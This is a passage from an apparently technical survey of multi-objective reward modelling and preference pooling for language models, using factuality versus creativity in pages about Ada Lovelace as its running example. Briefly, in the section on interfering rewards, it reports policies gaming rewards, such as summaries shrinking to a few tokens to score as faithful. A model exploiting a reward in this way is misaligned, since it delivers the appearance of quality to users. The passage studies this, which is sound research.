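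Separate normalization can also give noise in a judge's creativity scores the same influence as a real difference in accuracy. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on a small constant in the denominator to handle rewards that barely vary. Such a constant helps only if it is about as large as the noise, which a developer can estimate by having the judge score the same drafts several times.

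One reward can also be easier to earn than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems within a length limit, and the models learned to be brief long before they became more accurate. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On a set of competition problems, this raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. For popular science, the equivalent is to reward creativity only when an article passes the fact check, much like the threshold MODA sets for variety.

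### When training on one reward undoes another

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, showed how separate rewards can conflict during training. They trained one reward model to detect irrelevant or repetitive passages, one to detect factual errors and one to measure completeness, then trained a policy on a weighted sum of the three rewards. The relevance score rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then fell, while the completeness score did the opposite. The factuality score rose throughout.

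Changing only the weight on relevance also changed the other scores. The relevance and factuality columns give the share of passages or sentences that the reward models judged free of errors:

| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance reward discourages the policy from using background information from the supplied documents, which makes answers shorter but less accurate. When they removed the factuality reward, factuality on their development set fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. This was below the starting model's 73.5%, so training can reduce a quality that it doesn't reward.

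A formula from Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, predicts when this will happen. For a small training step of size $\eta$ on a combined score $s$, the change in the average of reward $r_m$ is approximately

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big(r_m(x,y),\, s(x,y)\big)\big]$$

A reward improves if answers with a high combined score also tend to score high on that reward. With an equally weighted sum of two rewards, the covariance between the creativity reward and the sum is $\text{Var}(r_{\text{creat}}) + \text{Cov}(r_{\text{creat}}, r_{\text{fact}})$, apart from a constant factor. In the four drafts about Lovelace, this is 0.0005 − 0.0040 = −0.0035, so training on the sum would make the policy less creative even though creativity has half the weight. If the two rewards are normalized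 separately and weighted equally, neither can have a negative covariance with the sum. This is a stronger reason to normalize than the loss of influence alone.

The formula covers only one small step, and Lu and Jiang found drops in accuracy that it didn't predict. They compared their own way of combining rewards with nine others on maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another target improved. All but one of those 19 runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, and a newer Qwen3 model mostly improved on all three targets. The same rewards can therefore conflict in one model and not in another.

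To check that the drop wasn't just unstable training, Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when trained on all three rewards. A summarization experiment bears more directly on factuality. A nearly empty summary contains few errors, and as training increased faithfulness to the source, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

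Their own method, COVER, raises a reward's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on the maths problems rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, but conciseness fell somewhat. At that target, COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step until it reached 74%, so a larger fixed weight might have done as well. COVER also did not prevent the summaries from collapsing.

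Other methods work on the gradients, the directions in which each reward would change the model's parameters. Suppose factuality improves most in the direction (3, 0) and creativity in the direction (−1, 1). Their sum, (2, 1), makes creativity slightly worse, while a step in the direction (0.5, 1) would improve both. RACO, a method by Chen, Li and colleagues, looks for such directions. It computes a separate DPO loss for each target and corrects the weighted gradient toward the target that would otherwise gain least. It uses the developer's weights for the targets to limit this correction, so that a target with a low weight can't dominate the update.

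Chen, Li and colleagues report that RACO achieved better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarization and safety in three model families. Lu and Jiang's comparison didn't include RACO, but it gives some reason for caution because four other gradient-based methods lost accuracy on the Qwen2.5 models. One of them, MGDA, fell 42 points from its peak in one model.

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a model with a shared network and a separate output layer for each target. Each layer learns from its own preference pairs. The model combines the layers' token scores only when it generates text, using weights that the user can change. Every target still trains the shared network, so this design limits interference between targets but doesn't rule it out. In tests on maths, human values and tutoring,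 adjusting the weights shifted the model toward the chosen target and left the others fairly stable.

Interference can also arise earlier, inside the reward model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on preferences for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on one. Nearly half of the neurons most associated with each goal were shared between the two. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these shared neurons from single-goal models into a model trained on both, activity from the helpfulness models and activity from the harmlessness models moved its scores in opposite directions.

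They also took the answers that either single-goal model judged correctly and measured how many the mixed model judged correctly too. On a factuality test, the figure was only 40%. But the mixed model got just 27% of the test right, and guessing among four answers gives 25%. With models this close to chance, much of what the single-goal models got right was probably luck, which a mixed model would not be expected to reproduce. The evidence from the shared neurons is more convincing, though it comes from models with at most a few billion parameters and from a different pair of goals.

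For factuality and creativity, the safest design is to train two separate reward models, which also lets the developer replace one without affecting the other. If that takes too much compute, ArmoRM is a compromise. Its ratings share one network, which stays frozen while each rating's output layer is trained, so training on one rating can't change the features another depends on.

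## Pooling the preferences of different user groups

The teacher and the magazine editor want different weights on factuality and creativity. If a developer trains one reward model on comparisons from both, the fitting procedure produces a compromise between those weights that nobody chose, and it differs from the one most people would expect from a vote.

### How much people disagree

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) provides the most direct evidence. The study surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, then had them talk to 21 language models. In the survey, participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Participants agreed much less about the importance of creativity, diversity and reflecting their values. Reflecting their values averaged 54,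 with a standard deviation of 26.

Nearly everyone surveyed wants accuracy, and they differ mainly in how much they also care about creativity. But the survey didn't ask anyone to give up one for the other, so a participant could rate both at 90. The ratings also correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular answers. Most of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, and the models had instructions to answer in about 50 words, which leaves little room for creative writing.

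The choices varied a good deal. In the US sample, people picked the most popular model only 45% of the time when it competed with three others. It also mattered whom the researchers asked, because when only men chose the model, the other participants tended to get one they liked less.

A newer dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. In a separate survey to prepare for it, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people to choose between answers written to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of these preferences.

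That survey didn't cover factuality or creativity, but it exposed a problem with how developers collect comparisons on any subject. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Raters can't show a preference for something they never see. If all four pages about Lovelace open with her date of birth, the editor can't show a taste for stories by choosing between them. Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Models trained on these sets learned preferences that models trained on independent samples did not, even when those samples came from 21 different models.

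### What a pooled reward model learns

Suppose users compare three pages about Lovelace: a plain factual one (A), a vivid factual one (B) and an invented one (C). 60% of users rank them A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each pair comes up equally often, and users always choose the page they rank higher. The same majority then prefers A to both B and C.

The fitted Bradley–Terry model nevertheless puts B first. If A's reward is 0, B's is 0.31 and C's is −1.24. These rewards don't match any of the pairs:

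| Comparison | Actual share | Share implied by the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three rewards could match them all, so the fit matches each page's average instead. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every answer $y$,

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

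For B, the left side is 0.58 + 0.82 and the right side is 0.40 + 1.00, so both equal 1.40. An answer with a higher reward has a higher implied average win rate, so the rewards must rank the answers by their actual average win rates. B ranks first because it wins 70% of its comparisons, followed by A with 60% and C with 20%.

The Borda count, a voting rule, produces this same ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks answers this way if all pairs are equally likely to be compared and the model can give each answer its own reward.

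With a small KL penalty, training then magnifies B's narrow lead, as it did for the snow stories, and the policy rarely writes A.

There is a good case for B, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of users put A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, and reports the classic complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. The complaint matters for creative work because, if A were an experimental story that 60% of readers love and 40% can't stand, and B a competent conventional one, the Borda count would rank the conventional story first.

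Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives people a reason to lie. In the example, users who want the plain page can get it by claiming to prefer the invented page to the vivid one. If more than a third of them do so, B's average falls below 60% and A comes first. The reward model then overestimates how highly invention is rated by the users who most want facts.

A routine data preparation step can change the winner too. Many developers ask several people about each pair and keep only the majority's answer, perhaps to remove noise. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

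### Which pairs people compare

With the Borda count, the winner depends on what the other candidates are. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which candidates come from any distribution, and an answer's score is its average share of wins against a candidate drawn from that distribution. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the shares of the three pages among the candidates, and count a page compared with itself as a tie. Then

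$$\text{Borda}(A) - \text{Borda}(B) = 0.1a + 0.1b - 0.4c = 0.1 - 0.5c$$

B ranks above A when invented pages make up more than 20% of the candidates, and below A when they make up less. A developer who runs a fact checker and discards most invented pages before anyone compares them can therefore change the winner from B, the vivid page, to A, the plain one, even though both are accurate and no user's preferences have changed. Asking for varied candidates, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues recommend, can have the opposite effect by making invented pages more common.

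Near-duplicates have the same effect. If the starting model writes four versions of the plain page, four of the vivid page and one invention, $c$ is 11% and A wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each answer according to how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other candidate. Answers in crowded regions count for less, so another paraphrase barely changes the rewards. But the weights depend on how the developer measures distance. A measure that puts the two factual pages close together and the invention far away would give C a large weight, which would help B.

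Leaving out a pair altogether can be worse. If nobody compares B with C, the best fit gives both a reward of −0.41, because each loses to A 60% of the time. The reward model then scores the vivid factual page and the invented one equally, although every user prefers the factual one.

### Contradicting a unanimous preference

Given enough comparisons of every pair, the Borda count never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers to it. A real reward model can rank the less preferred answer higher, because it scores all answers with the same parameters and can't adjust one answer's reward without changing others.

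Suppose a reward model can only measure length. Every user prefers a clear page to a slightly longer, muddled one, but in most other comparisons users prefer the longer page. The model therefore learns to reward length and scores the muddled page higher. Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a broad class of training losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can fail in this way when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes their setting as one in which each rater's own preferences also follow such a weighted sum, so the failure can occur even when every rater is consistent.

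The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes fixed features, whereas developers usually train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues regard fixed features as a convenient special case, though they cite later work that extends the failure to richer models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* mentions a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues, who proved that pooled training respects majority preferences if a single person labels each pair. This offers limited reassurance, since the "majority" on each pair is then just one person.

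### Finding disagreement in the labels

Before choosing another rule, a developer needs to know where users disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the criterion they were using. If a developer merges labels from raters who judge accuracy with labels from raters who judge originality, the result is a Borda count over the two criteria.

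Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In its simplest version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range means that people's choices about an answer are hard to predict from its text. For a whole dataset, $r^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that the text does explain.

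They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With this version of the method, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two together. The method detected the mixture without being given any information about it. A developer could run the same test on labels for accuracy and originality.

The formula has a weakness when used to compare user groups, because it treats the two scores as independent even though the same person judges both answers. It also can't distinguish two groups with firm, opposite tastes from one group whose members choose erratically.

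Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the ranges to make a reward model more cautious. Using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, they tested how often reward models scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on both sets of labels did so 25.1% of the time. A second version of their method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible scores, did so 32.1% of the time when they compared averages, but only 13.4% when they compared scores near the bottom of each range. This caution makes sense for safety, but in fiction it would penalize any story that divides its readers, so the ranges are more useful there for finding disagreement than for setting the reward.

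### Average utility and what comparisons leave out

Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, should guide how developers pool preferences. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), they see this pooling as a normative design choice rather than a neutral step. Developers can make this choice in practice. In synthetic experiments, *Differential Voting* (2026) reproduced several classical voting rules by changing only the training loss.

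One natural goal is to maximize users' average welfare, which takes account of how much people care, unlike a vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students about university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so pooled training removes that information. This helps the majority a little but does much greater harm to the students who need the grants.

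Unfortunately, comparisons may not reveal which answer is best on average. Here are two sets of utilities that produce exactly the same rankings of the Lovelace pages as before:

| | A, plain | B, vivid | C, invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority: 60% group | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Mild majority: 40% group | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Mild minority: 60% group | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
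| Mild minority: 40% group | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

B is best in the first case and A is best in the second. Since people make the same choices in both cases, no method that uses only those choices can always pick the best option.

People don't always choose the answer they prefer. Someone with only a slight preference will sometimes choose the other answer, so their choices give some information about how strong the preference is. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that pooled training still gives too much weight to unsure users and too little to confident ones. This happens because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time, so strong preferences affect the totals less than they should.

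Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility this can cost. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(y) - u(y'))\big)$. Here $s$ measures how sharply choices follow utility. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. They proved that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

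$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

To see where the loss comes from, suppose $s = 4$. For 17% of users, a vivid page has a utility of 1 and every other page has 0. For the remaining 83%, the vivid page has 0 and every other page has 0.1. The first group chooses the vivid page over another page 98% of the time and the second group does so 40% of the time, which averages to half across all users. Every comparison therefore splits evenly, and nothing in the data identifies the vivid page, although its average utility is 0.17 and that of the others is 0.083. With enough other pages in the set, a method can't do much better than picking one at random, which loses about half the available utility.

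One option is to collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three, can be enough to recover the different types of user under certain conditions. How long people take to decide can also indicate how much they care. Kirk and colleagues had participants rate answers on a scale, which records the strength of a preference directly, but people use scales differently, so one person's 80 may not equal another's.

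### Majority rule and Nash learning

Majority rule doesn't require measuring how strongly users prefer one answer to another. An answer wins if it beats each of the others in a majority vote, as A does. Adding or removing other answers doesn't change whether A beats B, so A stays first whether invented pages are rare or common.

Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose 40% of users rank the pages A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so whichever page is chosen, a majority prefers another one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. More raters alone can't make cycles almost certain, because when a large population ranks three answers at random, cycles occur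 only about 9% of the time. They are much more likely among the many answers that a language model could write.

Nash learning from human feedback, introduced by Munos and colleagues, handles cycles by letting the policy mix its answers. It looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random user prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself. With the cycle above, the solution is to write A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and no other policy beats this mixture. Without a cycle, it writes the majority winner every time, so in the original example all users get A.

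Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion possible, $D(s)$. The argument is short. No policy beats the Nash policy on average, including the one with the highest average utility, and the shape of the logistic function limits how much better a policy can be if it doesn't win more than half of its comparisons. Ordinary pooled training has weaker guarantees. With no KL penalty, they showed that its distortion is at most $D(s)^2$, and Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, later proved a limit of $2D(s)$ for the Borda count when voters rank all the candidates:

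| Sharpness $s$ | Nash learning | Borda, Gölz and colleagues | Borda, Alipour and Goyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.30 | 4.15 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer limit is lower only when $s$ is above about 3.8. When choices are noisy, the older limit already guarantees that the Borda count does nearly as well as Nash learning.

The gap is much larger when training has to stay close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues constructed a case with three answers, including one that appears in nearly all the comparisons but that the starting model almost never writes. Training can then only shift probability between the other two, whose rewards mostly reflect how each did against the rare one. With $s = 10$ and a suitable minority of 0.02% of users, training can favour an answer whose average utility is about one five-hundredth of the alternative's. The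 distortion in such cases grows exponentially with $s$, including under DPO.

That theorem is alarming, but less so as a forecast, because those numbers require the missing answer to appear in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as either of the others. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens if the candidates come from the starting model. For that case they know only the milder lower bound, which for large $s$ is about twice that of Nash learning. Developers have more reason to worry if they train on comparisons of another model's answers.

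There is less evidence from real language models. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) reports gains over other methods on benchmarks for instruction following, preference alignment and reasoning, but these gains don't show that each group of users is better off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes some of the links between voting theory and language model training as promising but not yet settled practice.

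Nash learning can also sacrifice factual accuracy. In the cycle, the policy invents its page 30% of the time, and a teacher who gets that page isn't helped by the fact that no other policy beats the mixture. Users' votes can show how much they value accuracy, but they can't settle whether Lovelace met Babbage in June. It is safer to enforce a minimum of factual accuracy separately and pool preferences only among the answers that meet it.

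### Protecting the worst-off group

When there is no cycle, majority rule can leave a minority with its last choice every time, as happens to the 40% who dislike the plain page. MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues, tries to prevent this. It infers groups from the raters' choices, fits a reward model $r_g$ to each group $g$, and trains the policy to raise the lowest group average:

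$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{g}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

When the majority is mild, the best single page by this rule is B, because the worse-off group still gets 0.9. When the minority is mild, the best page is A, which gives the worse-off group 0.8. In both cases, this page also has the highest average.

The two goals diverge when a small group is hard to please. Suppose 99% of users value the three pages at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.3, and the other 1% value them at 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The rule selects the invented page because its lowest utility is 0.3, compared with 0 and 0.1 for the other two. Relative to the second page, 99% of users lose 0.6 so that 1% can gain 0.3. Even a policy that can mix pages would write the invented one 89% of the time.

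The rule also compares one group's rewards with another's. A Bradley–Terry reward has no natural zero, so adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group counts as worst off. Measuring each group's gain over the starting model removes this constant, but the groups' rewards can still be on different scales. Small groups, which the method is meant to protect, also provide the least data for fitting their reward models.

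A less drastic option is to maximize average welfare while limiting how much any person or group can lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute such policies when each user's utility is a weighted sum of known features. A user counts as harmed if the model serves them worse than a random choice between the two answers would. On the Community Alignment data, both maximizing average utility and ordinary pooled training harmed some users.

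They also tested random dictatorship, which picks a user at random and follows that person's preferences. Under this rule, the model would write the plain page for 60% of requests and the vivid one for 40%, and no user could gain by lying about their preferences. It harmed some users as well. Alipour and Goyal proved that its distortion grows with the number of candidates, because one person's favourite may be of no use to anyone else.

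### When one policy serves every group

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested how pooling affects each group and how much a policy gains from knowing which groups a user belongs to. Their method, GLHF, extends Nash learning so that no fixed policy has a significant advantage within any group, even if the groups overlap. With enough data, each group gets the guarantee $D(s)$ that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the policy is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

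For one experiment, they used real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with groups based on traits such as age and expertise. For the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen characters who differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. The methods saw one comparison per person and never the ratings. These are the distortions for the worst-off group, and lower is better:

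| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| GLHF with group information | 1.08 | 1.07 |

For the coffees, both methods that ignored groups raised average welfare but made several groups worse off, and the worst-off group would have done better without training. For the answers about the sky, which are closer to the choice between plain and vivid pages, pooled training helped even the worst-off group, partly because two of the six answers were false and few characters liked them best. Pooling therefore worked well for rejecting errors that almost nobody wanted, but less well for choosing between good answers for different readers.

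The advantage of group information persisted when people's choices were noisy. At $s = 4$, GLHF had a worst-group distortion of 1.09 for the coffees and 1.06 for the answers, compared with 1.27 and 1.32 for Nash learning. But Brodkey and colleagues deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, which favors a method that uses group information. In the second experiment, a language model played the readers, and real readers with the same age and education may differ from one another far more.

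## Fitting one model to several user groups

A developer can train one model to give the teacher and the magazine editor different balances of accuracy and originality, if the model gets some information about who is asking. Users can state how much weight they want on each, or the system can infer the weights from their past choices. A company can also set the weights for everyone who uses its product, as a school might.

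Suppose a plain biography of Lovelace scores 2 for factuality and 0 for originality, and a short story scores 0 and 2. The teacher puts a weight of 0.8 on factuality and 0.2 on originality, and the editor does the reverse:

| User | Biography | Story | Chance of choosing the biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.6 | 0.4 | 77% |
| Editor | 0.4 | 1.6 | 23% |

The two users agree on every score but rank the pages in opposite orders. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons from equal numbers of teachers and editors would score the pages equally.

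### Stating the weights

One way to follow stated weights is to train a separate policy for each setting. MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization), the method of Zhou and colleagues, does this without reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer already has a factuality reward and a set of preference pairs labelled for originality. If factuality has weight $w$, the best policy for the combined reward satisfies

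$$w\,r_{\text{fact}}(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_{\text{creat}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Solving for $r_{\text{creat}}$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a DPO loss with an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{1-w}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right] - \frac{w}{1-w}\big[r_{\text{fact}}(x,y_c) - r_{\text{fact}}(x,y_r)\big]\right)$$

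The extra term makes each pair count for more or less depending on how much the two answers differ in factuality. Suppose $w = 0.5$ and training hasn't changed the policy yet. If the raters chose the story, which is two points less factual than the biography, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals 2 and the loss is 0.13. If they chose an answer that is two points more factual than the alternative, the expression equals −2 and the loss is 2.13. The second pair changes the policy about seven times as much.

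Zhou and colleagues tested how well MODPO balances factuality with overall human preference on questions that came with a reference text. It achieved a better balance than reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, and putting more weight on factuality barely lowered the preference score. Training one model took 9.4 GPU hours, compared with 34.0 for reinforcement learning. However, the researchers graded the answers with the same reward models they used in training, and no humans checked the results. Each weighting also needs its own model, so offering eleven weightings would take about 103 GPU hours and require storing eleven models.

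A preference-conditioned policy avoids this by taking the weights as an input. Training maximizes the weighted reward on average over many weight vectors $\mathbf{w}$, which come from a distribution $p$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\mathbf{w})}\big[\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y)\big]$$

MO-ODPO (multi-objective online DPO), from Gupta and colleagues, puts the reward weights in the prompt. At each training step, it draws a weight vector, rounds it to one decimal place and writes it before the user's request. The policy generates two answers, and each reward model scores them without seeing the weights. The answer with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the chosen one in an ordinary DPO update. The biography is therefore chosen over the story when factuality has a weight of 0.8, but rejected when the weight is 0.2. Since the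 two prompts differ only in their weights, the policy can fit both labels only by using the weights.

Other methods apply the weights to the models' parameters. Rewarded Soups, for example, trains one model per target and averages their parameters in the proportions the user asks for. Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO with several alternatives on two tasks, including summarization with one reward for overall quality and another for agreement with the source. MO-ODPO gave a better trade-off than the alternatives, although averaging two separately trained DPO models scored higher on each individual target. A language model judge also preferred MO-ODPO's answers, with win rates 3% to 15% higher than those of the alternatives.

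Multi-Objective Control (MOC) gives the weights a second role. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train a single policy on the weighted reward but also penalize it when its average rewards differ from the weights themselves. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the stated weight vector and $\phi$ a tolerance, the penalty is

$$\max\{0,\; \text{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}(x,y)],\, \mathbf{p}) - \phi\}$$

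where MSE is the mean squared error. This can select a balanced policy that a weighted sum would miss, such as model B in the earlier example. For a target of (0.5, 0.5), the mean squared error is 0.001 for B, which scored (0.55, 0.5), compared with 0.125 for A (0.9, 0.2) and 0.100 for C (0.3, 0.9).

The penalty makes less sense for factuality, though. If factuality averages 0.9 and the user asks for 0.5, the penalty by itself pushes factuality down. He, Yang and colleagues argue that a higher reward isn't always better when the aim is to match a user's wishes. That is reasonable for humour, one of their targets, but an editor can want more originality without wanting more errors.

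In tests on humour, helpfulness and harmlessness, changing the weights always changed MOC's balance of rewards in the right order, giving a rank correlation of 1.00. This was barely an improvement on Rewarded Soups, which averaged 0.98. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the change, so a setting that moved accuracy only from 60% to 61% could still get a perfect score. MOC had a larger advantage in hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the settings cover. For humour and helpfulness, it was 14.2 for MOC and 6.1 for Rewarded Soups. MOC's policy also handled weights that it hadn't seen in training, although these lay between ones that it had.

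### Choosing which weights to train on

A preference-conditioned policy can fail if its training covers the wrong weights. Gupta and colleagues draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. With two targets, $\alpha = 1$ makes all splits equally likely, a smaller value favours extreme splits, and a larger value favours even ones. On their chatbot task, a low $\alpha$ produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On their summarization task, the policy trained with a high $\alpha$ gave nearly the same kind of summary whatever the weights. The best $\alpha$ therefore depends on the task, and a developer may have to find it by trial and error.

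Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, let the distribution change during training. Their method, MAESTRO, treats the choice of weights as a game against an adversary:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w} \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\mathbf{w})}\big[\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{r}(x,y)\big]$$

At each step, the policy answers eight prompts using weights drawn from the current distribution. The program ranks the answers on each target, so that a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate. It then adjusts $\alpha$ to make the weights with poor results more common, and trains the policy on 64 prompts using weights drawn from the new distribution. Limits on $\alpha$ keep the distribution spread out, so training doesn't jump from one worst case to the next.

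None of the three fixed distributions tested did well on both pairs of targets. The one that favoured even splits was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. It took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.5 for Rewarded Soups and 101.9 for eleven separate policies. Part of the difference in time arises because MAESTRO trained for one pass over the data, while some of the rival methods trained for more.

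The adversary selects weights that produce low weighted scores, but a low score doesn't always mean that more training would help. Scores may be low at an even split because the targets conflict most there. The targets can also conflict too little for the weights to matter. On summaries, the rewards for quality and faithfulness were nearly independent, and many of MAESTRO's settings were worse than another setting on both. If a developer finds in testing that originality and accuracy rarely conflict, a control for trading one against the other will have little effect.

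When Lee, Cho and Park gave the same instructions to the base model, which hadn't been trained to follow stated weights, its answers barely changed. A policy trained on one pair of targets covered a range four to five times as wide as the base model's on a pair it hadn't been trained on, so it had learned something general about following weights.

Training doesn't always produce a reliable control either. In *Meta-Aligner*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that raising a weight sometimes lowered the matching score in Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes target scores into the prompt. When they derived training weights directly from reward scores, much as Preference Orchestrator does, the results were worse than with random weights. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights can guide an answer but not guarantee it. A developer should measure accuracy and originality at every setting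 before offering such a control to users.

### Asking for a level of accuracy

The teacher can't work out from a factuality weight of 0.8 how many errors to expect. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the user set the minimum share $c$ of facts in an answer that must be correct. The model should then include as much information as it can within that limit.

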